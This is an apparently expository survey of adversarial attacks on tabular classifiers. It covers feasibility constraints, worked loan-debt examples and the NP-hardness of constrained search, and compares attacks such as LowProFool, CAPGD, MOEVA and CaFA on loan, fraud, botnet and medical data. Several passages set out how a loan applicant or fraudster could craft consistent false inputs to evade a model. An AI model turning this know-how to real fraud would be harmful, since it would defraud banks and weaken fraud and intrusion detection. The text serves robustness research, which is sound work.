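Records that break the constraints may still pose a risk if the system doesn't check the constraints. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) argues that such records pose no risk because they are detectable. But a bank that never adds up the debts could accept the total of 15,001 euros, in which case an applicant can actually submit the "infeasible" record.

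### Two defendants who became 18

He and colleagues looked for broken rules in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with a label for the risk of reoffending. They show two records that DeepFool altered to change a logistic regression model's prediction from "Medium-Low" to "High":

| Feature | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 → 18 | 83 → 18 |
| Age category | Greater than 45, unchanged | Greater than 45 → Less than 25 |
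| Prior offences | 0 → 38 | 0 → 38 |
| Length of stay | 0 → 799 | 0 → 799 |
| Race | Caucasian → Native American | Hispanic → African-American |

The first record is inconsistent because an 18-year-old cannot be older than 45. In the second, the age category matches the new age, but He and colleagues think this is most likely a coincidence, since DeepFool ignores relations between features. The second record is still infeasible as an altered version of the original, because an 83-year-old cannot become 18.

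These two records are extreme cases. When attacking this model, DeepFool changed race in eight of about 1,400 records, and He et al. chose these two from the eight. Both end with the same number of prior offences and the same length of stay, which suggests that the attack pushed those values to the ends of their ranges. If those columns run from 0 to 1, these two changes alone have an ℓ2 length of 1.41, while the average for all of DeepFool's changes to this model's records was 0.41.

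DeepFool broke such rules much more often in the census data. Against a neural network, it changed race in 10% of 6,513 records, sex in 5% and marital status in 17%. (The counts for German Credit are identical to those for COMPAS, which looks like a copying error.)

FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack changed none of these features, although they have no rule against doing so. He and colleagues explain that the one-hot encoding prevented the changes. With a limit of 0.3, FGSM and PGD can lower the column for the original category from 1 to 0.7 and raise another from 0 to 0.3. The original category still has the largest value, so it stays the same when the columns are converted back. However, if the model read the values 0.7 and 0.3 directly, the attack broke the rule on types.

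### LowProFool on two diabetes records

He and colleagues also compared LowProFool's results on the Diabetes data with clinical reference ranges. They show two patients whom the logistic regression model classified as not having diabetes until LowProFool altered their records:

| Measurement | Reference values | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Under 140 normal, 200 or more diabetic | 86 → 199 | 74 → 199 |
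| Diastolic blood pressure | Under 80 normal | 68 → 56.17 | 68 → 55.53 |
| Skinfold thickness | 16.1 to 31.1 mm | 28 → 32.57 | 28 → 32.81 |
| Insulin | 16 to 166 | 71 → 30.80 | 45 → 2.65 |
| Body mass index | 40 or more severely obese | 30.2 → 67.1 | 29.7 → 67.1 |
| Age | None | 24 → 41.74 | 23 → 41.69 |

LowProFool pushed skinfold thickness above its reference range in both records and insulin below its range in the second. He and colleagues also call a body mass index of 67.1 unrealistic. DeepFool moved the same two measurements out of range in the second record, while Carlini and Wagner's attack kept both within range. There is no count of how often each attack produced out-of-range values across the test set.

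Reference ranges are a doubtful test of feasibility, though, because ill people often have measurements outside them. Both altered records have a glucose value of exactly 199 and a body mass index of exactly 67.1. Since LowProFool clips each feature to its observed range, these are almost certainly the highest values in the data, and each probably came from a real patient. The clipping also means the data must include an insulin value of 2.65 or lower, possibly a zero that marks a missing test.

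The change in age is a stronger reason to call the records infeasible. LowProFool made both patients about 18 years older, with ages of 41.74 and 41.69 in a column of whole numbers. Rounding would make the ages whole numbers, but no patient can age 18 years between two readings of the same record. The check missed this because it tested only ranges, and age had no reference range. The other measurements also fit together poorly. The first patient's body mass index more than doubled, while skinfold thickness, a measure of fat under the skin, grew by only 16%.

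### From a row of numbers to a real transaction

A model takes vectors as input, but an attacker has to produce a real application, website or payment. Researchers call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of vectors the feature space. A feature mapping turns each object into a vector. Reversing this mapping, known as the inverse feature mapping problem, is often impossible. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023) explains that an attack on the vector may end at a point for which no object can be found.

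*Constrained Adaptive Attack* assumes that every real object satisfies Ω, but a record that satisfies Ω may still be impossible, because the rules may be incomplete. Suppose a fraud model uses three columns about a card's last 24 hours, and an attack sets the number of payments to 2, the largest payment to 40 euros and the total to 100 euros. Each value is possible on its own, but two payments of at most 40 euros cannot add up to 100. The record counts as feasible unless Ω includes the rule that the total cannot exceed the number of payments times the largest payment.

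Even when an object exists, changing one feature may change others. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes the resulting vector as x + r + η, where r is the intended perturbation and η contains the side effects. The extra text that came with each added image on the phishing pages is one such side effect. When the mapping is complicated, the attacker generally cannot calculate η in advance, and η may undo the attack.

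Attacks on vectors are still useful as a first check. The same paper proves that an attack in the problem space can exist only if one exists in feature space, so if no vector within the constraints fools the model, no real object will. A failed search is weaker evidence because it may have missed a vector that works.

A real object must also still serve the attacker's purpose. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that existing attacks on real network traffic lack any evaluation of whether the altered traffic can still do harm. Traffic made harmless by the changes is no longer an attack, so a detector is correct to let it through.

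Financial models often use columns computed from many other records. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) studied such columns in credit card fraud at the company Feedzai. They distinguished the raw features a fraudster can influence, such as a payment's amount or time, from the engineered features the system computes from them. One engineered feature counts a card's transactions over the last 24 hours. If an attack changes this count directly from 5 to 12, someone has to work out which other transactions must move into that period. Moving them changes other counts and totals, and there may be no arrangement of transactions that produces the desired record.

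Melo and colleagues therefore change the raw features and recompute the rest. If a card's payments over the last hour total 1,200 and the fraudster reduces the current one from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150. If he switches to another stolen card, the card's transaction count returns to 1. Changing the time is harder because different transactions may then fall within each period. Recomputing everything exactly would be slow, so they estimated the affected columns with averages and regression models and dropped those they could not estimate well. Records with a changed time are only approximately feasible as a result.

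They also measure the size of an attack by its cost to the fraudster, on a scale from 0 to 100 that they developed after interviewing experts. Hiding the network address scores 3, for example, and switching to an entirely new card scores 49. Even random search fooled the model on about 20% to 80% of the attacked transactions, depending on the cost limit. Recomputing the columns therefore did not make the model safe, although the team did not submit the altered transactions to a live system.

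### How many studies address feasibility

In their review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 44 address feasibility in some way. They count types and ranges together:

| Constraint | Studies that address it |
|---|---|
| Types and ranges | 38 |
| Features that cannot change | 33 |
| Relations between features | 28 |

Relations are the least common, probably because they are the hardest to handle. Of the 28 studies, 19 enforce explicit rules, and in most of these the researchers wrote the rules by hand. A study that only rounds and clips values still counts towards the 44, so that total is a poor measure of how many attacks produce records that could exist.

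The review also reports that 13 studies address all three kinds, five address only types and ranges, and five address only relations. These figures cannot all be correct. If 44 studies account for the totals in the table and at least ten of them address only one kind, then at least 21 must address all three.

The other conditions get far less attention. Only 11 of the 53 studies consider whether an altered record is plausible, and six consider whether it keeps its true label.

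## Why weighting features cannot guarantee feasibility

A record can become infeasible even when an attack barely changes it, so a small weighted norm does not guarantee feasibility. If the data obey even one equation between features, then for any positive feature weights and any limit on the weighted norm, some records within the limit are infeasible, and clipping does not remove them.

Suppose total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt. Let v be the weight of total debt and ε the limit on the weighted norm. Changing total debt alone by ε/(2v) gives a weighted norm of ε/2, which is within the limit, but the total no longer equals the sum of the two debts. Clipping does not correct this, because a slightly wrong total is still within the range of totals that real applicants have.

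Ballet and colleagues compared the size of LowProFool's changes with the distance from each original record to its nearest neighbour in the data. On three of their four datasets, the weighted changes were on average 77% smaller than the weighted distances. On the fourth, Australian Credit, the changes were about four times as large as the distances. The team took the small changes as a sign that the altered records are hard to notice. But small changes are not evidence that the altered records are feasible, because impossible records exist arbitrarily close to every real one.

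The claim depends on the kind of rule. If features vary continuously and the only rules are ranges, clipping enforces all of them and every output is feasible. Small changes can also satisfy inequalities between features. A borrower with 8 open accounts out of 20 can misstate either number slightly without claiming more open accounts than total accounts. But if all the accounts are open, overstating the open accounts or understating the total, even slightly, breaks the rule. A small weighted norm also still allows a large change to a feature with a small weight.

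### Three debts that must add up

Suppose a loan application lists a mortgage debt of 100, a card debt of 20 and a total debt of 120, all in thousands of euros. A linear model adds the three entries to get a risk score, and the applicant gets the loan if the score falls by at least 12. The feature weights are 0.6 for the mortgage, 0.1 for card debt and 0.6 for the total, so a change to card debt counts as the least noticeable.

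The formula for attacking a linear model gives the change with the smallest weighted norm. It lowers card debt by 11.4 and the other two entries by 0.3 each. The application then lists debts of 99.7 and 8.6 and a total of 119.7, but the two debts add up to 108.3. If each column runs from 0 to 500 in the data, clipping to that range leaves all three values unchanged.

Now suppose the applicant considers only applications in which the total equals the sum of the two debts. Each thousand he takes off his debts also comes off the total, so it lowers the score by two. The two debts together must fall by 6, and so must the total. The least noticeable way to split this reduction between the debts makes them 99.8 and 14.2, for a total of 114.0.

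The weighted norm of this consistent lie is 3.65, which is 3.1 times the inconsistent lie's 1.17. Almost all of the increase comes from the total, a heavily weighted entry that the inconsistent lie barely changes. In the ordinary norm, the consistent lie is smaller, at 8.4 compared with 11.4.

### How the search leaves the real records

The squared weighted norm is a sum of terms that each involve only one feature. Lowering card debt by 6 therefore adds the same amount to the sum whether or not the total also falls.

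Clipping also treats each feature separately. The records it allows form a box with one dimension per feature. The applications whose debts sum to the stated total form a flat surface through this box. The surface has zero volume, so a point chosen at random from the box has zero probability of lying on it. If the values are whole numbers, the probability is above zero but still small. For example, if two debts each run from 0 to 100 and the total runs from 0 to 200, one combination in 201 adds up.

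LowProFool starts from a real application, which lies on the surface, and does not choose its changes at random. A step stays on the surface only if the total changes by exactly as much as the two debts combined. In the example, the first step depends only on the loss, and because the coefficients are equal, it lowers all three entries by the same amount. The total therefore falls by half as much as the two debts combined. Later steps may cross the surface again, but they will hardly ever land on it.

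As with the 3.3 pets earlier, rounding can undo the change of class. If the form accepts only whole thousands, 99.7, 8.6 and 119.7 become 100, 9 and 120. The score now falls by 11 instead of 12, so the applicant does not get the loan, and his debts still do not add up. Rounding moves each entry by up to half a unit, so it can shift the score by up to half the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 1.5 here. The consistent lie still works after rounding, since 100, 14 and 114 add up and lower the score by exactly 12, but with other numbers it might not.

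Ballet and colleagues worried that clipping might cause deadlocks, in which the gradient points only in a direction that the range limits forbid, but they report that this did not occur in practice. A deadlock would show up as a failed attack, but an application whose figures no longer add up would not, because the model scores impossible applications in the same way as any others.

### Models that agree on every real application

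An attack on impossible records may measure something that has no bearing on real ones. In any real application, the three entries in the example add up to twice the total debt. A model that doubles the total and ignores the two debts would therefore give every real applicant the same score. So would a model that doubles the two debts and ignores the total. Real applications cannot reveal which of these models a bank is using, but the weighted attack gives a different result for each:

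| Risk score | Altered application (mortgage, card, total) | Stated total minus true sum | Weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage + card + total | 99.7, 8.6, 119.7 | 11.4 | 1.17 |
| 2 × mortgage + 2 × card | 99.8, 14.2, 120.0 | 6.0 | 0.59 |
| 2 × total | 100.0, 20.0, 114.0 | −6.0 | 3.60 |
| 3 × mortgage + 3 × card − total | 99.9, 16.1, 120.0 | 4.0 | 0.39 |

The best consistent lie is the same for all four models and has a weighted norm of 3.65. But under the weighted attack, the model in the last row looks about nine times as easy to fool as the one that doubles the total. This difference comes entirely from how the models treat applications whose figures do not add up, and those applications never reach the model if the bank checks the sums.

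The last row also shows that careful weighting cannot guarantee feasibility. That model's score rises with the two debts and falls with the total, so the attack always lowers the debts and raises the total, whatever positive weights it uses. A linear model's coefficients can easily have opposite signs like these when some columns duplicate information in others.

For the model in the first row, reducing the weight of total debt from 0.6 to about 0.099 makes the attack return the best consistent lie. But this value depends on the model's coefficients, so it may stop working when the bank retrains the model. In a neural network, the gradient also varies from record to record, so weights that work for one applicant may not work for another.

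### Why weighting can make matters worse

With equal weights, the attack on the original model lowers each entry by 4, which leaves the stated total 4 too high. The unequal weights raise this discrepancy to 11.4, because the attack then changes mainly card debt and hardly changes the total. As the weight of card debt approaches zero, the discrepancy approaches 12.

Uneven weights also let an attack reduce the weighted norm more by breaking the consistency rule. With equal weights, obeying the rule increases the minimum norm of a successful perturbation by only 6%, but with the unequal weights, it more than triples the norm.

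The features with low weights may also be ones that the attacker cannot change, because a feature's correlation with the label does not measure whether the attacker controls it. Suppose the bank gives each application a branch code that barely correlates with repayment, but the model has learned to use it. LowProFool would favour changing the code, although no applicant can. In the botnet data used by *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, the attacker can alter only 432 of the 756 features, and correlation weights would not reflect this restriction.

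Other low-weight features may be computed from the rest. If total debt has a weight of 0.1 and the two debts that make it up have 0.6, the attack lowers the total by 11.4 and barely changes the two debts. But if the bank's software calculates the total from the debts, the applicant cannot enter the false total.

Raising the weight of such a feature only discourages changes to it. In the original example, the attack lowers total debt by 316 euros. Multiplying that entry's weight by ten reduces the change to about 3 euros, and multiplying it by a hundred reduces it to about 3 cents. Only an infinite weight reduces it to zero. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe how, in practice, attacks mask such features instead.

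A mask can keep individual features fixed, but it cannot enforce relations between features that change. If the applicant's attack masks only the total, it can still lower card debt alone, so the entries no longer add up. If it masks all three entries, every output is consistent, but the attack can no longer produce the false but consistent entries 100, 14 and 114.

As with salary and taxable income earlier, replacing the weights with a matrix could reduce the error, because a matrix can penalise the discrepancy between the stated total and the actual sum. Suppose the attack minimises the squared weighted norm plus κ times the squared discrepancy. With κ = 0, the stated total is 11,400 euros too high. The error falls to about 960 euros with κ = 1 and about 10 euros with κ = 100. It never reaches zero for a finite κ, so a bank that checks the sum to the euro would still reject the application.

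### Discarding, repairing or building in the rules

Discarding infeasible results ensures that every remaining record obeys the rules, but it can leave no records at all. In the debt example, the attack produces only one final record, and it is infeasible. Checking every record along the search path helps little, since hardly any of them lie on the surface. The bank might then conclude that the applicant cannot cheat, even though false but consistent figures would have got him the loan.

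The attacker could also repair the record afterwards by making the debts add up. There are several ways to do this, and they have very different effects:

| Method | Mortgage, card, total | Fall in score | Weighted norm | Wins the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the total | 99.7, 8.6, 108.3 | 23.4 | 7.10 | Yes |
| Recompute the card debt | 99.7, 20.0, 119.7 | 0.6 | 0.27 | No |
| Move to the nearest consistent application | 103.5, 12.4, 115.9 | 8.2 | 3.31 | No |
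| Search only consistent applications | 99.8, 14.2, 114.0 | 12.0 | 3.65 | Yes |

Recomputing the card debt restores its original value and undoes nearly all of the attack. Moving to the nearest consistent application in the ordinary norm loses about a third of the fall in score. Recomputing the total works, but the change is almost twice as noticeable as necessary and would exceed a limit of 5, for example. The attacker could then shrink the change by about half, which gives the best consistent false application. This is easy here because both the model and the rule are linear.

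Repairing one relation can also break another. Suppose the application includes the ratio of total debt to income, which was 3.0 with an income of 40,000 euros. After total debt falls to 108.3 thousand euros, the ratio must change to 2.71. The attacker can recompute the columns in order if the rules form a chain, but if they form a loop, each correction may undo an earlier one.

An attack can also learn what real records look like instead of relying on written rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues' review includes 13 studies that do this, mostly with generative models, which learn to produce new records similar to those in the data. But a model that produces continuous values will also tend to break rules that require exact equality. The review cites work by Stoian and colleagues in which up to 99% of generated records broke the rules of the data.

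The remaining option is to build the rules into the search. Once the search enforces them, the weights can still work well as a preference among feasible records. In the last row of the table, with the weights applied, most of the change to the two debts was in card debt.

### Two different guarantees

An attack that builds in the rules might offer a feasibility guarantee, which means that every record it returns satisfies the rules. It might also offer a search guarantee, which means that it returns a feasible adversarial example whenever one exists within the limit on the size of the change.

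An attack can meet the feasibility guarantee by checking its results at the end and discarding any that are infeasible. An attack that never returns an example also meets this guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't measure how good an attack is. The search guarantee is that an attack will find a feasible adversarial example of a given size if one exists. A bank needs the search guarantee before it can treat a failed attack as evidence that no attack of that size is possible.

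Both guarantees are possible when the model and the relations are linear and the features are continuous. The attack then has to minimise the weighted norm subject to linear conditions, and standard methods solve this exactly and quickly. The debt example is one such case. Using either whole-number features or a neural network makes the search guarantee much harder to provide.

### Whole numbers and yes-or-no answers

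Suppose an applicant needs 10 more points from a linear model, and his changes may have a weighted ℓ1 norm of at most 6. He can change three yes-or-no answers:

| Answer | Points gained | Feature weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 3 |

Changing answer A gains the most points per unit of weight. But if he changes A first, he has 2 units left, which is not enough to change B or C, so he is stuck at 7 points. The solution is to change B and C instead. A continuous feature would avoid this problem because he could change it partway.

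With three answers, he can try all eight combinations. With 20 there are about a million, which is still easy for a computer, but with 60 there are more than 10¹⁸. The example is a small case of the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case. Such a method for any NP-complete problem would yield one for all of them. More generally, Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that it is NP-complete to decide whether a set of linear conditions has a solution when some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Feature types and linear relations between features can together impose such conditions.

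### Neural networks

With a neural network, the search can be hard even if every feature is continuous. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks built from ReLU nodes, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It shows that deciding whether any input satisfies given linear conditions on the network's input and output is NP-complete, although the proof had gaps that others later filled. An attacker faces this problem if the conditions on the input are the rules of the data and the condition on the output is the class he wants.

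The idea of the proof is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has n yes-or-no unknowns and a list of requirements, such as "x₁ is yes, or x₂ is no, or x₃ is yes". Each requirement has three alternatives, and at least one of them must hold. Deciding whether some set of answers meets every requirement is a well-known NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. Sälzer and Lange translate it into a network with a single hidden layer, which computes

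score = Σ_i |x_i − ½| − Σ_j max(0, 1 − s_j)

where x_i is the answer to unknown i, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and s_j counts the alternatives that hold in requirement j. ReLU nodes can compute both kinds of term. If every input is between 0 and 1, an answer of exactly 0 or 1 adds ½ to the score, and anything in between adds less. Each requirement that the answers fail subtracts 1. The score therefore reaches its maximum of n/2 only when every answer is a clear yes or no and every requirement holds.

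Suppose a bank grants loans to applications that score n/2 or more. An attack that always found a successful application when one existed would also solve every puzzle of this kind. Each input only has to lie between 0 and 1, which clipping already enforces, so the search can be hard even without relations between features. The limit on the norm does not help if it allows every application in the range.

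Sälzer and Lange showed that the part of the network in Katz and colleagues' proof that was supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1 also accepts every value in between. They replaced it with a part that works and supplied a missing step in the argument that a proposed solution is quick to check. These repairs did not change the proof's conclusion.

The search is difficult because there are so many cases. Each ReLU node either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the attacker fixes which nodes do which, the network becomes linear and the search becomes easy. Ten nodes give 1,024 cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) if the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed bound.

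Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, avoids most of these cases by deciding about each node as late as possible. It either finds an input that meets the conditions or proves that none exists, so it offers the search guarantee. They used it on 45 networks from a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLU nodes. For certain inputs, they proved that small changes could not alter the network's advice. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, describes the results as promising but notes that the number of cases may still grow exponentially at worst.

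These worst-case results make it very unlikely that any fast method can always find a feasible adversarial example when one exists. A simple gradient search may still succeed against a particular bank's model within seconds.

### When there is nothing to find

Even a perfect search fails if no feasible adversarial example exists within the norm limit. In the debt example, the best inconsistent lie has a weighted norm of 1.17 and the best consistent one has 3.65. If the limit is 2, an attack can succeed only by ignoring the consistency rule. A bank that tested its model with the unrestricted attack would count this applicant as able to cheat, although he could do so only by submitting debts that do not add up.

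In other cases, no limit is large enough for a consistent lie about debts to change the risk score. Suppose the score is the mortgage plus the card debt minus the total debt. It is zero for every real application and stays zero under any lie that keeps the total consistent. Lowering only the card debt by 12 makes the application inconsistent and changes the score to −12.

A failed attack does not show whether feasible adversarial examples exist within the limit. On the botnet data, the combined attack proposed in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* found none for two of the five models, counting infeasible records as failures. But the attack can easily miss examples that exist. For another of the models, robust accuracy was 94% after the usual 100 rounds of the attack's evolutionary search and zero after 1,000 rounds.

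### Rules that nobody wrote down

Both guarantees also depend on the list of rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain that enforcing rules gives strong assurances of validity only if the rules are sound and complete. A missing rule lets impossible records through, such as the record with two card payments of at most 40 euros each and a total of 100 euros.

A rule that is too strict excludes records that could exist. The search guarantee then covers only part of what a real attacker could do, and the model looks safer than it is. Rules inferred from data can be too strict, because a pattern in the sample may be a coincidence, or too loose, because a genuine rule may go undetected. Five studies in the review extract their rules automatically.

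Rules can also contradict each other. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* notes that its method can return invalid records when the features' ranges conflict with the relations between them and the attack may make large changes. Suppose the largest mortgage in the data is 400, the largest card debt is 80 and the largest total is 450, because no applicant had both of the largest debts. An attack could raise the debts to 400 and 80, which are both within range. The total must then be 480 to satisfy the sum, but at most 450 to satisfy its range. The range for the total is wrong, because a real person could have both debts.

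## Attacks that build the rules of the data into the search

LowProFool's search doesn't account for relations between features, so it can satisfy them only by chance. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* tested how often it does, and compared LowProFool with attacks that use the data's rules during the search.

### LowProFool under written rules

The team wrote down the rules for four datasets covering web addresses, Lending Club loans, botnet traffic and intensive-care patients. They trained five neural networks on each, then altered records from the class that an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses. An altered record counted as a success only if it satisfied every rule, changed the model's prediction and lay within an ordinary ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from the original.

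LowProFool left robust accuracy unchanged to one decimal place in 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network, and lowered it from 69.5% to 69.2% in the other, which used the loan data. Across the whole test, LowProFool succeeded on three records, while CAPGD, a gradient attack that the team designed, succeeded on more than 6,700. CAPGD cut one loan model's robust accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%.

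The team did not count LowProFool's failures by cause, so it is unclear how many came from breaking the rules. The distance limit may have caused some of them. In He and colleagues' tests, the average ℓ2 length of LowProFool's changes was above 0.5 for every model, so many of them would have exceeded this limit. The high value of λ may also have kept the search from moving far enough to change the model's answer.

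Some evidence suggests that broken rules do not fully explain why LowProFool never succeeded on web addresses. *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checked the output of plain PGD against written rules for the same datasets. Only about a third of the web addresses PGD altered broke a rule, although plain PGD does nothing to enforce the rules. LowProFool would have to break rules far more often than PGD for broken rules alone to explain its failure.

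*Constrained Adaptive Attack* also doesn't explain how LowProFool handled categories. It describes the attack as extendable to all types of features, but the appendix gives only λ, the step size and the number of steps. The distance limit of 0.5 may have ruled out category changes anyway. If every column runs from 0 to 1, changing a yes-or-no answer moves the row a distance of 1, and changing a one-hot category moves it 1.41, so both would exceed the limit. Repeating the test with each of the three conditions dropped in turn would show which one LowProFool fails.

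### A penalty for every broken rule

Simonetto and colleagues, who introduced the four kinds of constraint, also designed an attack called CPGD (constrained projected gradient descent). It gives each rule a penalty, which is zero if the record obeys the rule and otherwise measures how far the record is from obeying it:

- For a = b, the penalty is |a − b|.
- For a ≤ b, it is max(0, a − b).
- If two rules must both hold, it is the sum of their penalties.
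- If at least one of two rules must hold, it is the smaller of their penalties.

For example, the Lending Club rule requires a term of 36 or 60 months and no more open accounts than total accounts. An application with a 48-month term, 21 open accounts and 20 total accounts has a penalty of min(12, 12) + 1 = 13. The term adds more to the penalty than the accounts do only because its error is a larger number, so the scale of the columns matters here too.

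CPGD takes steps like PGD's, but it tries to increase the loss minus the sum of the penalties. This works poorly for equations. If the stated total debt is wrong, the penalty pushes it toward the correct total equally hard however small the error is, so the search tends to jump back and forth across the correct total without landing on it. This is why CPGD also includes a repair step.

Even so, CPGD barely did better than LowProFool. At best, it lowered one network's robust accuracy on web addresses from 93.4% to 88.5%, and it had no effect on the loan models. The settings may explain this. With only ten steps, its schedule starts with a step size of 0.05 and divides it by ten after each step. If the program scales the gradient to length 1, as is usual with an ℓ2 limit, the gradient steps cover at most 0.056 in total, a ninth of the permitted distance. These results are therefore weak evidence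 against penalties in general.

CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD) keeps the penalties but changes the search. The step size starts at twice the permitted distance and is halved when progress stalls. Each move includes a quarter of the previous one, which smooths the path. CAPGD runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the distance limit, in case the original is surrounded by infeasible records.

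When an equation defines one column in terms of others, CAPGD recomputes that column after every step. In the earlier debt example, the applicant has a mortgage debt of 100, a card debt of 20 and a total of 120, in thousands of euros, and gets the loan if the three entries together fall by 12. Suppose each step lowers every entry by 1. After the first step, the application lists 99, 19 and 119, and CAPGD changes the total to 118. After three steps, it lists 97, 17 and 114. The total is correct and the three entries together have fallen by 12, so the applicant gets the loan. An attack that recomputes the total only at the end cannot take this correction into account as it searches.

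In tests that removed parts of CAPGD, dropping the repair after every step raised the robust accuracy of one loan model from 6.3% to 30.4%. It hardly changed the results on web addresses, where the rules are inequalities and if-then rules, which this repair does not address. On the intensive-care data, removing the adaptive step size had the largest effect, raising one network's robust accuracy from 10.2% to 42.3%.

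CAPGD had no effect on any of the botnet models. Two of the dataset's 360 rules are equations that involve 90 columns each. One of them requires two ways of adding up the sent packets to agree. Both sides are sums, so the repair has no single column to recompute and skips the rule. Even when the team enforced only one of these equations and no other rules, CAPGD had no effect. When they enforced only the 34 rules on packet size, it reduced one model's robust accuracy to zero. An attacker could try solving the equation for one column and recomputing it, provided that he controls that column and its value stays within its range.

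### Searching by evolution

MOEVA, also by Simonetto and colleagues, does not use the gradient. It keeps a population of altered versions of one record, combines and mutates them, and selects which survive to the next generation. Selection favors versions that change the model's answer, stay close to the original and have low penalties.

MOEVA is much slower than CAPGD, but it can succeed where the gradient doesn't help. On the botnet data, it reduced one model's robust accuracy from 96.1% to zero and another's from 95.1% to 40.8%. CAPGD succeeded on 477 records where both MOEVA and the greedy graph search that Kireev and colleagues use failed. CAA (constrained adaptive attack) therefore combines CAPGD and MOEVA, running CAPGD first and MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD fails. For one loan model, CAA took 10 seconds, compared with 50 for MOEVA alone.

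The table gives robust accuracy averaged over the five networks, with infeasible records counted as failures.

| Data | No attack | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 93.4% | 93.4% | 91.4% | 34.3% | 34.8% | 27.6% |
| Loans | 67.7% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 18.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% |
| Botnet traffic | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| Intensive care | 76.5% | 76.5% | 75.5% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 45.2% |

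Because CAA checks every result, each success satisfies the written rules. But it is not guaranteed to find a record that works when one exists, and several results show that it misses some. One loan model had a robust accuracy of 38.5% with a distance limit of 1 but 48.9% with a limit of 5, although the larger limit permits every record that the smaller one does. A random forest on the loan data had a robust accuracy of 22.3% when attacked directly but 5.3% against records made to fool neural networks.

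MOEVA can also discard a successful record. On one loan model, CAA was slightly less successful when MOEVA ran for 1,000 generations instead of 100. The team explain that when no version is better than another on every goal, MOEVA must still drop some, and may drop a successful one. A population ten times as large prevented this but took 3.4 times as long. It would be simpler to store every success as soon as it appears.

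An attack can fail for reasons other than the rules. One botnet model kept a robust accuracy of 95.3% even with only the packet-size rules enforced, and those rules had not protected some of the other models.

High robust accuracy can also be misleading, because the test attacks records from only one class. A useless model that assigned every record to this class would have a robust accuracy of 100%. Three of the five intensive-care models trained on a mixture of adversarial and synthetic records scored exactly 100%, which may mean that they predict death for every patient.

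### Mining the rules from the data

Somebody has to write down the rules for CAPGD and MOEVA. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts them from the data with methods from database research. Its rules are denial constraints, each listing comparisons that cannot all be true of a pair of records. For example, a rule might forbid two applications from having the same mortgage debt and the same card debt but different total debts.

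CaFA first mines these rules from a sample, tolerating a few violations so that one mistyped record does not eliminate a genuine rule. It then runs TabPGD, a version of PGD that respects each feature's type and range and tries to change only a few features by small amounts. Finally, it uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to adjust the altered record so that it obeys the mined rules. Heuristics help keep the record misclassified during this last stage.

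In their basic form, denial constraints compare one column with another, so they cannot express that two debts add up to a total. They can only approximate the sum through other records. The inconsistent application from the debt example has debts of 99.7 and 8.6 but a total of 119.7. If the sample contains an applicant with debts of 100 and 10 and a total of 110, a mined rule can catch the error, because lower debts cannot give a higher total. But if the total is only slightly wrong, there may be no applicant close enough to reveal it, especially where the data are sparse.

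Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on three datasets and two types of neural network. CaFA produced more records that both fooled the model and obeyed the mined rules than earlier attacks did. In a phishing test, records that satisfied its rules were also easier to turn into real pages than records from earlier methods.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also combined TabPGD with rules mined by an older method, Valiant's algorithm. Counting only records that obeyed those rules, the success rate was 87.6%, compared with at most 60.0% in earlier work. The earlier researchers had taken their low success rates as a sign that constraints make models more robust. The higher rate suggests that much of this apparent robustness came from a weak search.

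Other researchers have begun to use CaFA as a standard test. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, use it on three tabular datasets to compare neural networks with kernel machines, which classify a record by its similarity to the training records. They choose CaFA because it ensures valid inputs, but it can do so only as far as the mined rules are correct and complete.

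### Learning what real records look like

An attack can also use a model of the data instead of explicit rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe an attack by Mathov and colleagues that handles relations between features through a trained encoder, a network that represents each record as a point in another space. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* lists the same attack as not supporting relations. The two descriptions are compatible if "relations" means learned patterns in the first and explicit rules in the second. For example, an encoder can learn that total debt usually rises with card debt without ensuring that total debt equals the sum of the individual debts.

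The same weakness affects Adv-VAE, a later attack that shares authors with He and colleagues' study of imperceptibility. It uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses records into a continuous space and decodes points in that space back into records. The attack searches the compressed space, so its results should resemble real data. Zhou and colleagues counted how often its records and those of other attacks broke written rules, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5:

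| Data | PGD | Adv-VAE | CaFA | CAPGD | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 32.4% | 38.2% | 23.6% | 25.7% | 4.1% |
| Loans | 58.5% | 45.6% | 52.1% | 48.9% | 22.6% |
| Botnet traffic | 72.1% | 75.4% | 63.2% | 65.7% | 51.5% |
| Intensive care | 45.6% | 42.9% | 42.3% | 34.6% | 13.1% |
| Malware | 25.2% | 32.8% | 22.1% | 18.7% | 7.5% |

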